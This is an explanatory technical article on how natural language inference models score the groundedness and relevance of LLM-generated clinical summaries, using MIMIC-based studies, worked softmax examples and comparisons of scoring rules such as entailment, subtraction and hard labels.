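# Measuring groundedness and relevance of LLM-generated clinical text with natural language inference models

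## What is a natural language inference model, and why use one on clinical text?

A large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, can condense the notes from a hospital stay into a page or less. Somebody then has to check each statement in the summary against a record that is too long to reread. A natural language inference (NLI) model can help automate part of this check. It takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. If the first text is a patient's notes and the second is a generated sentence, the estimate becomes a score for how well the notes support the sentence.

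Hospital records mix structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory values, with free text. Much of the free text is clinical notes, which nurses, radiologists, oncologists and others write during the stay, each in the style of their training. When the patient leaves, a clinician writes a discharge summary of the whole admission. In *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*, Mehenni (2025) links reviewing these records to clinician burnout, and warns that a single invented word or value in an automatic summary could have disastrous consequences for the patient.

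Much research on clinical text relies on MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of databases of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, open to researchers with certification. According to *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018), one version, MIMIC-III, holds 2,078,705 notes on 38,597 patients, with about 320 tokens (roughly, words) per note. The average patient therefore has about 54 notes, totaling about 17,000 tokens.

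### The task and its labels

Every NLI example is a pair. The premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the text tested against it. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. Romanov and Shivade asked clinicians to write hypotheses for sentences from MIMIC-III, and these pairs come from the resulting dataset, MedNLI:

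| Premise, from a note | Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT, AST, and lactate were elevated as noted above | patient has abnormal lfts | entailment | ALT and AST are liver enzymes; "lfts" are liver function tests |
| Chest x-ray showed mild congestive heart failure | The patient complains of cough | neutral | Heart failure can cause a cough but need not |
| Aorta is mildly tortuous and calcified | the aorta is normal | contradiction | A twisted, calcified aorta is not normal |

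"Follows" has a weaker meaning here than in logic. The task grew out of research competitions that began in 2005. *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), from the US standards agency NIST, repeats the standard definition: a premise entails a hypothesis if people who read the premise would normally conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true. In another MedNLI pair, the premise describes a woman who could not speak but seemed to understand well, and the clinician's entailed hypothesis was that she had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. This doesn't follow logically, since a breathing tube would also have kept her from speaking, but a clinician reading the note would probably infer it.

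*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) sets rules for entailment that carry over well to clinical text. Entailment runs in one direction. For example, "the patient has type 2 diabetes" entails "the patient has a chronic condition", but not the reverse. The whole hypothesis must follow from the text, so a sentence that joins a documented diagnosis to an undocumented one fails. Very probable inferences count as entailment. Even with these rules, the organizers dropped 19.2% of the pairs because annotators disagreed, usually over a hypothesis that was more specific than the text or that stated as fact what the text gave only as an opinion. A summary that changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" poses the same difficulty, so some cases a clinical checker must decide are hard for people too.

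### The training data

A neural network needs a great many examples to learn the labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times as many as earlier similar datasets. They showed online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their sample answers were, respectively, "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

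Two captions contradict each other only if they describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a boat that sank in the Pacific and one about a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat, and are neutral if they refer to different boats. Tying both sentences to one photo largely solved this problem for SNLI. Sentences in a patient's record aren't tied to a single moment in this way. "No fever" on Monday and "fever of 39 °C" on Wednesday can both be correct, but a model that learned from photo captions may well label the pair a contradiction.

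*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a more varied set, the MultiNLI corpus (MNLI). Its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Four more annotators labelled each pair in the development and test portions. All five labels were the same for 58.2% of these pairs, and an individual label matched the majority 88.7% of the time. MNLI premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. Neither corpus contains clinical notes, and Williams and colleagues avoided genres that would be too difficult for untrained annotators.

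### From two texts to three probabilities

The usual NLI model is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and generates no text itself. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set the pattern. They first trained a network on books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden words, using the context on both sides. Then they fine-tuned it, which means that they continued training on labelled examples of one task, with a small classification layer on top. For an NLI pair, the computation runs as follows:

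1. The software joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the texts. It also tags every token with the text it belongs to.
2. In each layer, the network recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mix of the vectors of all tokens, in both texts. This is self-attention. Through it, "elevated" in the premise can affect the vector for "abnormal" in the hypothesis.
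3. After the last layer, the vector of the front marker depends on both texts. The classification layer multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and returns one number, a logit, for each label.
4. A function called softmax converts the three logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, kept this scheme and changed how the network handles word order. BERT adds a token's content and position together into one vector. DeBERTa keeps them apart, with a vector $H_i$ for the content of token $i$ and a vector $P_{i|j}$ for its position relative to token $j$. Leaving out learned weight matrices and a scaling factor, the attention score between two tokens is

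$$A_{i,j} = H_i H_j^\top + H_i P_{j|i}^\top + P_{i|j} H_j^\top$$

The first term compares the contents of the two tokens, and the other two relate the content of one token to the relative position of the other. Word order can change the meaning of clinical text, as in "heparin stopped, warfarin started" and "warfarin stopped, heparin started". Accuracy on MNLI rose from about 72% for the best model that Williams and colleagues tested to 86.7% for BERT and 91.1% for DeBERTa. DeBERTa's accuracy is slightly above the rate at which a single annotator matched the majority.

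The softmax step is easy to do by hand. For logits $z_1, z_2, z_3$, the probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}$$

Take the liver-enzyme pair from the table and suppose, purely for illustration, that a model returns these logits:

| Label | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3.0 | 20.09 | 20.09 / 23.17 = 0.867 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 2.72 | 2.72 / 23.17 = 0.117 |
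| Contradiction | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 / 23.17 = 0.016 |

The entailment score, which is the probability of the label "entailment", is 0.867. It depends on the differences between the logits. If the neutral logit were also 3.0, the score would fall to about 0.50 with the entailment logit unchanged. The score is the model's estimate of a label, learned from annotators' choices, and not the probability that the patient has abnormal liver tests.

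The order of the probabilities in step 4 differs between models. On Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* returns them in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction, while *nli-deberta-v3-large* uses contradiction, entailment, neutral. Code written for the first model would report the second model's contradiction probability as the entailment score, so the sentences that most contradict the notes would be scored as the best supported.

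One reason to consider these models for hospitals is that they are small. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters (learned weights), and Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune it in at most an hour on a single Google machine-learning processor. Mehenni points out that most healthcare institutions lack the hardware for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that privacy rules sometimes require patient data to stay on the premises. A small encoder fits those limits more easily than a very large LLM judge (an LLM prompted to decide whether a statement is supported).

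### Supported by the notes is not the same as true

Groundedness is the degree to which an LLM's statements follow from the source notes it was given. Summarization researchers usually call it faithfulness. It differs from medical truth, since a statement can follow from the notes and still be false, or be true without any support in them.

An NLI check can catch errors that an LLM introduces, but not errors already in the record, because the model compares the LLM's statements only with the record's text. Suppose a surgeon removed a patient's right kidney, but a colleague typed "left" by mistake in the only note about the operation. A summary that copies "left nephrectomy" is false, but it should get a high entailment score because it is grounded in the note. A true statement can also be ungrounded. If an LLM correctly guesses that a patient is allergic to penicillin, but the allergy isn't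 in any note, a good NLI model should give the statement a low score.

General medical knowledge makes the boundary less clear. The liver pair requires some, since the premise never mentions the liver. Under the NIST guidelines, text and knowledge together may entail a hypothesis, but knowledge alone may not. A note about a broken wrist therefore doesn't support "metformin lowers blood glucose", even though the statement is true. An encoder's architecture doesn't enforce this rule, so only testing can show whether a given model follows it.

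*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) treats a summary that adds correct background as accurate but inconsistent with its source. It counts such additions as errors because earlier work had found that what summarizers added was mostly wrong. Clinicians have a further reason to count them as errors, because they can't check a statement against the notes if it has no source there.

An unsupported statement can either contradict the source or add to it. Against the x-ray and aorta premises in the table, "the aorta is normal" is a contradiction, while "the patient complains of cough" is new information. Both should get a low entailment score, which does not distinguish neutral from contradiction. This is appropriate for measuring groundedness because new information is unwanted in a summary even though it is merely neutral in NLI terms, as Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) noted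 in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*. But the two statements require different checks. A reviewer can check the aorta statement against the radiology report. The cough may be real and documented elsewhere, so checking it can mean searching the rest of the record or asking the patient. The separate neutral and contradiction probabilities preserve this distinction, which is lost if only the entailment score is stored.

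### Early failures, and what changed

Researchers tried NLI on machine-written news summaries well before LLMs wrote clinical ones, and the first results were discouraging. Falke and colleagues had a summarizer produce up to 100 alternative summaries of each article and used an NLI model to pick the best supported. They scored each summary sentence by the highest entailment score it received from any single article sentence, then averaged these scores across the summary. On the test articles, the share of summaries with an error rose from 26% to 29%. That test used ESIM, an older design than BERT. A BERT model had cut the share from 42.1% to 28.0% in a preliminary trial, but it was not available to the team for the final test. All five models they tried, BERT included, also made obvious mistakes. One article described a house, built for a former Australian prime minister, that had opened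 for inspection after his death. Every model gave the claim that the house "was built for inspection" an entailment score of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues concluded that models trained on NLI datasets "transfer poorly" to summaries. They suspected that this was because news text was unfamiliar to the models and because the models tended to score sentences higher when they shared words. Laban and colleagues describe a similar failure from 2020, when off-the-shelf NLI models distinguished consistent from inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance.

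Those results apply to the models available at the time. Laban and colleagues attributed the poor results to a mismatch in length, since the models were trained on single sentences but tested on whole documents. In their example, a model gave a three-sentence summary a score of 0.91 against the full article, although the article did not support the last sentence. When the model compared that sentence with each article sentence separately, the highest score was only 0.04. Their best method, which scores sentence pairs and learns how to combine the scores, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) of 74.4% across six datasets of news summaries.

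Length cannot fully explain the improvement, though, because Falke and colleagues had already compared single sentences, and the simpler of Laban's two methods combines the scores by the same rule, taking the maximum and then the average. Better NLI models account for part of it, as *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) also points out. Other groups changed the training data. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, turned question-answering datasets into NLI pairs with long premises, and *Falsesum* (2022) paired whole documents with automatically corrupted summaries. Both reported better detection of factual errors in summaries. However, *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) found that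 using a whole long document as the premise still adds noise to the score, and that NLI models still rely on wording copied from the source.

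## How is groundedness scored, and why is the source note the premise?

In November 2024, Mehenni and Zouaq used entailment scores to measure the groundedness of text that LLMs had extracted from MIMIC-III notes. Mehenni's thesis later extended their conference paper.

### From a note to a score

Mehenni and Zouaq wanted an LLM to turn each note into a list of medical concepts with a short value for each, so that clinicians could look up single facts. They built and scored the lists in five steps:

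1. An annotation program called MedCAT finds the medical concepts in a note. It links them to SNOMED CT, an ontology (a structured catalogue of concepts and the relations between them).
2. For each concept, an LLM receives the note and a request to summarize, in one short sentence, everything in it about that concept. If the note has nothing on it, the LLM should answer "N/A".
3. The software joins concept and answer into one string, "[concept] : [extracted value]". In an example from Mehenni's thesis, the concept is "Finding of heart rhythm" and the value is "A regular supraventricular rhythm of indeterminate mechanism".
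4. A DeBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI takes the note as the premise and the string as the hypothesis, and returns the entailment score.
5. The average of these scores is the groundedness score.

For $n$ extracted values, with $d_i$ the note, $c_i$ the concept, $v_i$ the value and $p_{\text{ent}}(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ the entailment score, the groundedness score is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{\text{ent}}(d_i,\; c_i : v_i)$$

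This version gives every value the same weight. Mehenni and Zouaq write that they average over the lists, one per note, which could also mean that every note has the same weight. If one note has a single value that scores 0.9 and another has nine values that score 0.5 each, the average is 0.54 when values count equally and 0.70 when notes do.

The test used 1,000 randomly chosen values from a set of 400 hospital admissions. Two small LLMs, Phi-3 and Zephyr, extracted the values with three decoding methods (ways of choosing the next words). Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Diverse beam search develops several candidate answers in parallel and pushes them to differ. Ontology-constrained decoding, the new method, also develops several candidates but re-ranks them after every ten tokens. It favors those that name concepts related in SNOMED CT to the one in the prompt,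 and those that share two-word sequences with the note.

| Decoding method | Groundedness, Phi-3 | Groundedness, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Ontology-constrained decoding | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The paper gives no error bars, but we can roughly bound the standard error. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of $m$ have a variance of at most $m(1-m)$. If each mean covers 1,000 independent values, the standard error of the difference between two means in the table is at most about 0.016. The gain of 0.07 over greedy search is more than four times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 0.02 from diverse beam search with Phi-3 could easily be due to chance. Values from the same note aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

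Even a real difference in scores may not reflect a real difference in groundedness. Mehenni and Zouaq point out that their NLI model had no medical training and that no human assessed the results because they lacked time with medical experts. They warn that the scores may not always be trustworthy. The decoder also rewards wording shared with the note, and NLI models tend to favor such wording, so part of the gain may come from copying.

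In the thesis, Mehenni replaced the NLI score with Prometheus-2, an LLM fine-tuned to evaluate text, which picked the better grounded of two extractions. For extractions generated by four other LLMs, it picked constrained decoding over greedy search in 58% to 81% of the comparisons that had a winner. For one of the four, diverse beam search beat constrained decoding by 52% to 48%. The improvement over greedy search therefore holds under a second kind of evaluator, but Prometheus-2 has no specific medical training either.

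### Four statements about one note

A short invented note makes the scoring easier to follow:

> 74-year-old man with pneumonia. Denies chest pain. Started ceftriaxone and azithromycin. Creatinine 1.8 on admission, 1.1 at discharge.

Ceftriaxone and azithromycin are antibiotics. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so the fall suggests that the patient's kidney function improved.

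Suppose an LLM generates four statements from this note. The table gives the correct label for each, along with invented probabilities that illustrate what an NLI model might return.

| Generated statement | Type | Correct label | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient received ceftriaxone and azithromycin. | supported | entailment | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The patient reported chest pain. | contradicted | contradiction | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
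| The patient has type 2 diabetes. | added | neutral | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| The patient received ceftriaxone and vancomycin. | half right | neutral | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The groundedness score of the four statements is (0.96 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.325.

The fourth statement isn't entailed, because it names both a drug in the note and vancomycin, an antibiotic that the note doesn't mention. One could argue that it even contradicts the note, since a note that names the antibiotics would normally name all of them. A hypothesis is entailed only if all of it follows from the premise. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that has an LLM judge apply the same rule, scoring 1 for full entailment and 0 for anything less.

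A real NLI model may well give such a statement an intermediate score, as in the table, because much of it matches the note. The score applies to the whole statement, so 0.30 does not mean that 30% of it is supported. An ideal model would score it near zero. To give credit for the correct half, evaluators have to split the statement into two atomic facts, one for each drug, and score them separately.

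### Why the note has to be the premise

*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a 2021 survey, describes a factually consistent summary as one that its source document entails. In these metrics, the source is therefore the premise and the summary is the hypothesis.

Swapping the premise and hypothesis makes "The patient received ceftriaxone and azithromycin" the premise and the whole note the hypothesis. The statement is true to the note, but it doesn't establish the patient's age, the pneumonia, the chest pain findings or the creatinine values. The correct label is therefore neutral, and a good NLI model would give an entailment score near zero. Even a summary that covers most of the note, such as "A 74-year-old man received two antibiotics for pneumonia, and his creatinine fell to 1.1", doesn't entail that he denied chest pain or that his creatinine was 1.8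 on admission. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so nearly every faithful summary would fail.

The swapped score would also be high for some bad outputs. Suppose an LLM copies the entire note and adds "The patient has lung cancer". This text entails everything in the note, so its swapped score should be near 1 despite the invented cancer. With the note as the premise, the same text should score near zero because the note doesn't support the diagnosis. Putting the generated text in the premise removes the penalty for inventing things, because added text can then supply extra support instead of adding claims that the note must support. The reversed direction is useful for other purposes if the hypothesis is short, as in Mehenni and Zouaq's relevance score, where the hypothesis is just the concept.

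The premise should also contain everything the LLM was allowed to use, which can be more than the patient's record. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had three LLMs explain simulated menstrual-health records to patients. In one setting, the prompt supplied plain-language definitions of medical terms. A summary could then correctly explain that heart rate variability is the variation in time between heartbeats, but this would count as unsupported if scored against the record alone, because no patient's record contains that explanation. When Ayadi and colleagues added the definitions to the premise, the share of unsupported statements fell significantly for all three LLMs. The definitions contain no patient data, so in principle they cannot support a claim about a particular patient.

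The same problem arises in a hospital if an LLM summarizes several notes and the checker is given only one. A correct statement from another note would then look invented. Mehenni and Zouaq avoided this by extracting each value from a single note and checking it against that note. A summary of a whole admission needs a much longer premise, which can exceed an NLI model's input limit.

### What the concept prefix does to the hypothesis

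An extracted value is often a fragment. "1.1" isn't a claim, so an NLI model cannot sensibly decide whether the invented note entails it. "Creatinine : 1.1" is close to a claim but still incomplete, because "Creatinine : 1.8" matches the note equally well and neither string gives a date.

The prefix also makes the hypothesis stronger, since the string now implies that the value belongs to the concept. "Ceftriaxone" appears in the note, but "Disease : ceftriaxone" is wrong, and a low score for that string would reflect the mismatch between concept and value. The groundedness score therefore also captures some relevance errors.

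A real case in Mehenni's thesis is less clear-cut. For the concept "Electrocardiogram abnormal", constrained decoding returned a normal heart rhythm and rate, followed by an abnormality. Mehenni marked the first part as irrelevant to the concept, but not as false. With the prefix, the hypothesis describes the electrocardiogram as abnormal and then the rhythm as normal. An NLI model could reasonably give this a lower score than it would give the value alone.

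"N/A" answers are even harder to interpret. In another of the thesis's examples, both greedy search and diverse beam search returned "N/A" for the concept "Disease", while constrained decoding returned a low-grade fever and infected incisions. "Disease : N/A" could mean that the patient has no disease, that the note doesn't mention one or that the question doesn't apply. Mehenni and Zouaq don't specify whether such answers count toward the average. If they do, a method that abstains more often could score higher or lower on groundedness depending on how the NLI model classifies "N/A".

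The string's form is also a problem because MNLI consists mostly of ordinary sentences, not labels followed by a colon. For a later dataset in the thesis, Mehenni had an LLM rewrite such pairs as full sentences, so that "age: 10 years old" became "The patient is 10 years old". This brings the hypothesis closer to the NLI model's training data, but the thesis acknowledges that the rewriting LLM can introduce its own errors. An evaluator would then score the rewritten sentence, not the original output.

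The prefix may also raise scores overall. MedCAT found each concept in the note, so the prefix often repeats words from the premise. This would affect all three decoding methods alike and shouldn't change their ranking much, but it makes the absolute scores harder to interpret. Mehenni and Zouaq report no scores without the prefix, so the size of these effects is unknown.

### Turning three probabilities into one score

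Mehenni and Zouaq keep the entailment probability and discard the other two. *FENICE* (2024), which introduces a metric for checking summaries, instead subtracts the contradiction probability from the entailment probability, in order to penalize claims that conflict with the source. A third option is a hard label, which is 1 if entailment is the most probable label and 0 otherwise. The three rules give these scores for the four statements about the invented note:

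| Generated statement | Entailment | Entailment minus contradiction | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received ceftriaxone and azithromycin (supported) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Reported chest pain (contradicted) | 0.01 | −0.94 | 0 |
| Has type 2 diabetes (added) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Received ceftriaxone and vancomycin (half right) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.035 | 0.25 |

The two rules differ mainly in how they score neutral statements. The invented diabetes scores 0.03 on the first rule, near the bottom of its 0 to 1 scale, and −0.02 on the second, near the middle of its −1 to 1 scale. Subtraction thus places an invented diagnosis about halfway between a supported statement and a contradicted one.

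This can change how LLMs compare. Suppose a second LLM makes the same four statements but replaces the false chest pain with another invented diagnosis, which gets the same probabilities as the diabetes. Its average entailment score is 0.33, almost the same as the first LLM's, and its average hard label is still 0.25. But its average under subtraction is 0.265, compared with 0.035 for the first. Subtraction therefore makes the second LLM look much better grounded, although three of its four statements still lack full support. The entailment score and the hard label are better measures of groundedness for this reason. Subtraction makes sense for someone who considers a contradiction worse than an addition.

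A difference near zero is also ambiguous. The model may have assigned most of the probability to neutral, or about 0.5 each to entailment and contradiction.

The penalty can even disappear if software compares a claim with one source sentence at a time and keeps the highest score, as *FENICE* does. For example, the claim that the patient reported chest pain might score −0.94 against "Denies chest pain" and −0.01 against an unrelated sentence about creatinine. The maximum is −0.01, so the contradicted claim gets the score of a neutral one.

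The choice of probabilities may matter less than these examples suggest. Laban and colleagues trained their checker for news summaries on different combinations of the three probabilities. With their best NLI model, balanced accuracy was 74.4% with entailment alone and 74.0% with entailment and contradiction. With two other NLI models, adding contradiction raised it slightly, from 69.2% to 70.2% and from 72.6% to 73.0%. The neutral probability alone performed worst with all three models. However, their checker learned how to weight the probabilities, so these results don't test plain subtraction.

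Hard labels are the easiest to explain, because their average is the share of statements that the model labels as supported. Ayadi and colleagues instead report the share not labelled entailment, which fell from 24.2% with a basic prompt to 17.8% with a prompt that included the definitions and instructions to stay close to the record. However, hard labels discard the model's uncertainty, so entailment scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

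Hard labels also depend on the exact rule. If the probabilities are 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction, entailment is the most probable label, so the statement counts as supported under Ayadi's rule. It would fail the rule that *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) applied to summaries of clinical trials, because that rule requires an entailment score above 0.5.

Williams compared three measures on the same summaries: the mean entailment score, the mean contradiction probability and the share of sentences above 0.5. The mean entailment score agreed best with a human annotator's overall ratings, but the correlation was only 0.30 over 51 summaries. None of the three tracked the annotator's ratings for unsupported claims. Williams argues that a plausible invention can get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the source. That would explain the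 result for a score based on the absence of contradiction, but an entailment score should be low for such a claim because the correct label is neutral. A high score would therefore be an error by the NLI model rather than a result of how the score is defined.

### What an average hides

Averaging sentence scores can make a serious error look like a small general weakness. In the example from Laban and colleagues with the unsupported last sentence, the scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 average to 0.67. The average would have been 0.985 without the last sentence, but 0.67 alone doesn't show that only one sentence was at fault.

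The same applies to the 0.90 for constrained decoding. If all 1,000 scores were either 0 or 1, 100 values would lack support, compared with 170 for greedy search. If every score were 0.90, the NLI model would be fairly confident about every value. A hospital would respond differently to these two results, and a histogram of the scores would distinguish them.

The average score also depends on how many statements the text contains. If one unsupported statement scores 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.80 with five statements and 0.95 with twenty. An LLM can therefore raise its average by adding safe statements, such as the patient's age, without correcting anything. The average also gives each statement equal weight, so an invented drug allergy lowers it no more than an invented cough.

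Mehenni's thesis defines a summary as grounded only if every statement in it can be traced to the source and verified there. This definition is stricter than an average score can measure. The lowest score in a summary is closer to it, but is sensitive to mistakes by the NLI model. If the model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported statements, and the mistakes are independent, a completely faithful summary of 20 statements has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of containing at least one low score.

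Averages from different studies are not comparable either. Williams also used a DeBERTa model with the source record as the premise, but the mean entailment scores were only 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Phi-3 scored at least 0.83 in Mehenni and Zouaq's study. This gap doesn't show that Phi-3 is far more grounded, because the studies scored different kinds of text. Williams scored full sentences written for patients, doctors and insurers against clinical trial records, whereas Mehenni and Zouaq scored short extracts against the notes they came from. Some of Williams's low scores probably reflect real errors, since the annotator found many unsupported claims, but paraphrase and the choice of NLI model may explain others. Groundedness scores are most useful for comparing outputs with the same type of source, form of hypothesis and NLI model.

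## What does the score measure when the generated text becomes the premise?

When the generated output is the premise, the entailment score measures whether the output supports the hypothesis, rather than whether the note supports the output. Evaluators use the concept that prompted the output as the hypothesis when the score is meant to show relevance. To measure completeness, or how much of the information that belongs in the output is there, they use sentences from the note or facts from a clinician's own summary as hypotheses.

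### The relevance score

Mehenni and Zouaq scored relevance with the same DeBERTa model that they used for groundedness, again on 1,000 extracted values. They had built each prompt around a concept, so they expected a relevant answer to entail that concept. With $v_i$ the extracted value and $c_i$ the concept, the relevance score is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{\text{ent}}(v_i,\; c_i)$$

| Decoding method | Relevance, Phi-3 | Relevance, Zephyr |
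|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Ontology-constrained decoding | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Under greedy search, both LLMs had a groundedness score of 0.83, but their relevance scores differed by 0.25, so the two scores measure different things. By the same rough bound as for groundedness, the standard error of the difference in relevance between two methods is at most about 0.022 for Phi-3 and 0.017 for Zephyr. Constrained decoding improved relevance over greedy search by 0.07 for Phi-3 and 0.06 for Zephyr, more than three times these bounds. Diverse beam search improved it by 0.01 for both LLMs, which could easily be due to chance.

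One part of the constrained decoder's ranking rewards text that names concepts below the prompted one in SNOMED CT, such as a particular drug when the prompted concept is "drug". Naming a particular drug also allows a text to entail "drug". Rewarding such text may really improve relevance, but it also makes the decoder and the evaluator favor similar text.

The relevance formula does not include the note. "Vancomycin was given" entails "antibiotic" just as well as "Ceftriaxone was given" does, even though the invented note mentions only ceftriaxone. A high relevance score is therefore not evidence that a value is faithful to the note.

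The opposite failure is a value that is true to the note but irrelevant to the concept. In an example from Mehenni's thesis, the value for the concept "Pain / sensation finding" is "The patient has an inferior myocardial infarction of indeterminate age". This wording is typical of an electrocardiogram report, where it means that the tracing shows damage to the heart muscle from a heart attack, but not when it happened. If the note contains this finding, the value is well grounded. But a clinician can't infer from it whether the patient has pain, since some heart attacks are painless. The correct label for the pair is probably neutral, though a model that has learned to associate heart attacks with pain might score it highly. In the same list, the value for "Laboratory test" describes an abnormality on an electrocardiogram, which is not a laboratory test in the usual sense. Such mistakes matter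 in a list that clinicians search by concept, because a correct fact is hard to find under the wrong heading.

### Good answers with low scores

Good answers can also get low scores. The table shows five possible values for concepts someone might look up in the invented note, with the correct NLI label for each when the hypothesis is the concept alone.

| Concept | Extracted value | Good answer? | Correct label |
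|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Ceftriaxone was given | yes, though incomplete | entailment |
| Chest pain | No chest pain | yes | contradiction |
| Drug allergy | N/A | yes, the note mentions no allergy | neutral |
| Creatinine | Creatinine | no, it adds nothing | entailment |
| Chest pain | Creatinine fell to 1.1 | no, it is off the point | neutral |

Even a model that labelled every pair correctly would count only the ceftriaxone value and the bare word "Creatinine" as relevant.

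The ceftriaxone case works as intended, provided the model encodes the fact that ceftriaxone is an antibiotic. Entailment runs in only one direction, so the value "An antibiotic was given" is neutral for the concept "ceftriaxone". Answers therefore score higher when they are at least as specific as the concept, which seems reasonable.

"No chest pain" is the best possible answer for its concept, because the note contains nothing else about chest pain. Scoring it is difficult because the hypothesis, "chest pain", is not a claim, and the model has to treat it as one. The denial contradicts the hypothesis if the model reads it as "the patient has chest pain", but entails it if the model reads it as "the text mentions chest pain". Measuring relevance requires the second reading, but NLI training pairs mostly describe people and events, which probably makes a model favor the first.

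This affects a lot of clinical text, because clinicians routinely record what they looked for and did not find. In Mehenni's thesis, for example, one of the values for the concept "Clinical finding" is "No acute intracranial hemorrhage or mass effect". An LLM that correctly extracts many such negative findings could get a low relevance score.

Mehenni and Zouaq also report the average of groundedness and relevance for each method, but negated findings make this average hard to trust. With ideal labels, "No chest pain" scores 1 for groundedness and 0 for relevance, while the false value "The patient reported chest pain" scores 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so the average doesn't distinguish a true denial from an invented symptom.

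"N/A" entails nothing about allergies, so an LLM that correctly abstains loses points if such answers count toward the score. Mehenni acknowledges that constrained decoding does not favor abstention and can produce irrelevant text when the concept is absent from the note. Part of constrained decoding's higher relevance score could therefore come from answering when it should have abstained. Evaluators can avoid this problem by leaving "N/A" answers out of the average and reporting separately how often they are correct.

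The bare word "Creatinine" has the opposite problem. A text entails itself, so an LLM could get a nearly perfect relevance score by repeating every concept. Its groundedness score might also be high, since "Creatinine : Creatinine" makes no claim beyond the note. An answer could therefore do well on both scores without giving the reader any information.

### Testing what the text is about

Writing the hypothesis as a full sentence can make its intended reading explicit. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, used such sentences to classify texts without any training examples for the labels. The text is the premise, and each hypothesis is a template filled in with a candidate label, such as "this text is about sports" for a topic, "this text expresses anger" for an emotion, or "The people there need shelter" for an emergency. A BERT model trained on ordinary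 entailment data then predicts which hypotheses follow from the text.

The template corrects the main error when applied to the invented note. "No chest pain" entails "This text is about chest pain", but "Creatinine fell to 1.1" does not. The template doesn't help with the other two cases, because "N/A" is still not about drug allergies and the word "Creatinine" is still about creatinine.

It is less certain whether real models handle the template well. *EpiLens* (2026) tested a DeBERTa model on epidemiology papers, with hypotheses of the form "This paper is about" followed by a label. The results varied widely between classification tasks. Replacing the label names with one-sentence definitions lowered the scores on most tasks, so spelling out an awkward SNOMED CT name such as "Pain / sensation finding" may not help. In *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning*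 (2024), changing the verb in the template moved the average F1 score (which balances missed labels against false ones) by about 20 points. The best template also differed between models, with three different templates needed to get the best results from the study's four NLI models.

Other kinds of model may suit the task better. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) compared 38 models on 22 classification datasets and found that NLI models stopped improving as they grew larger. A reranker, a model that search engines use to score how well a document matches a query, did best, with an average F1 score of 0.72. LLMs with 4 to 12 billion parameters reached up to 0.67 and did particularly well at identifying topics. Matching documents to queries is also closer to measuring relevance than testing for entailment is. However, none of these studies used clinical notes, so a hospital would have to test any of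 these methods on its own text, including plenty of negated findings.

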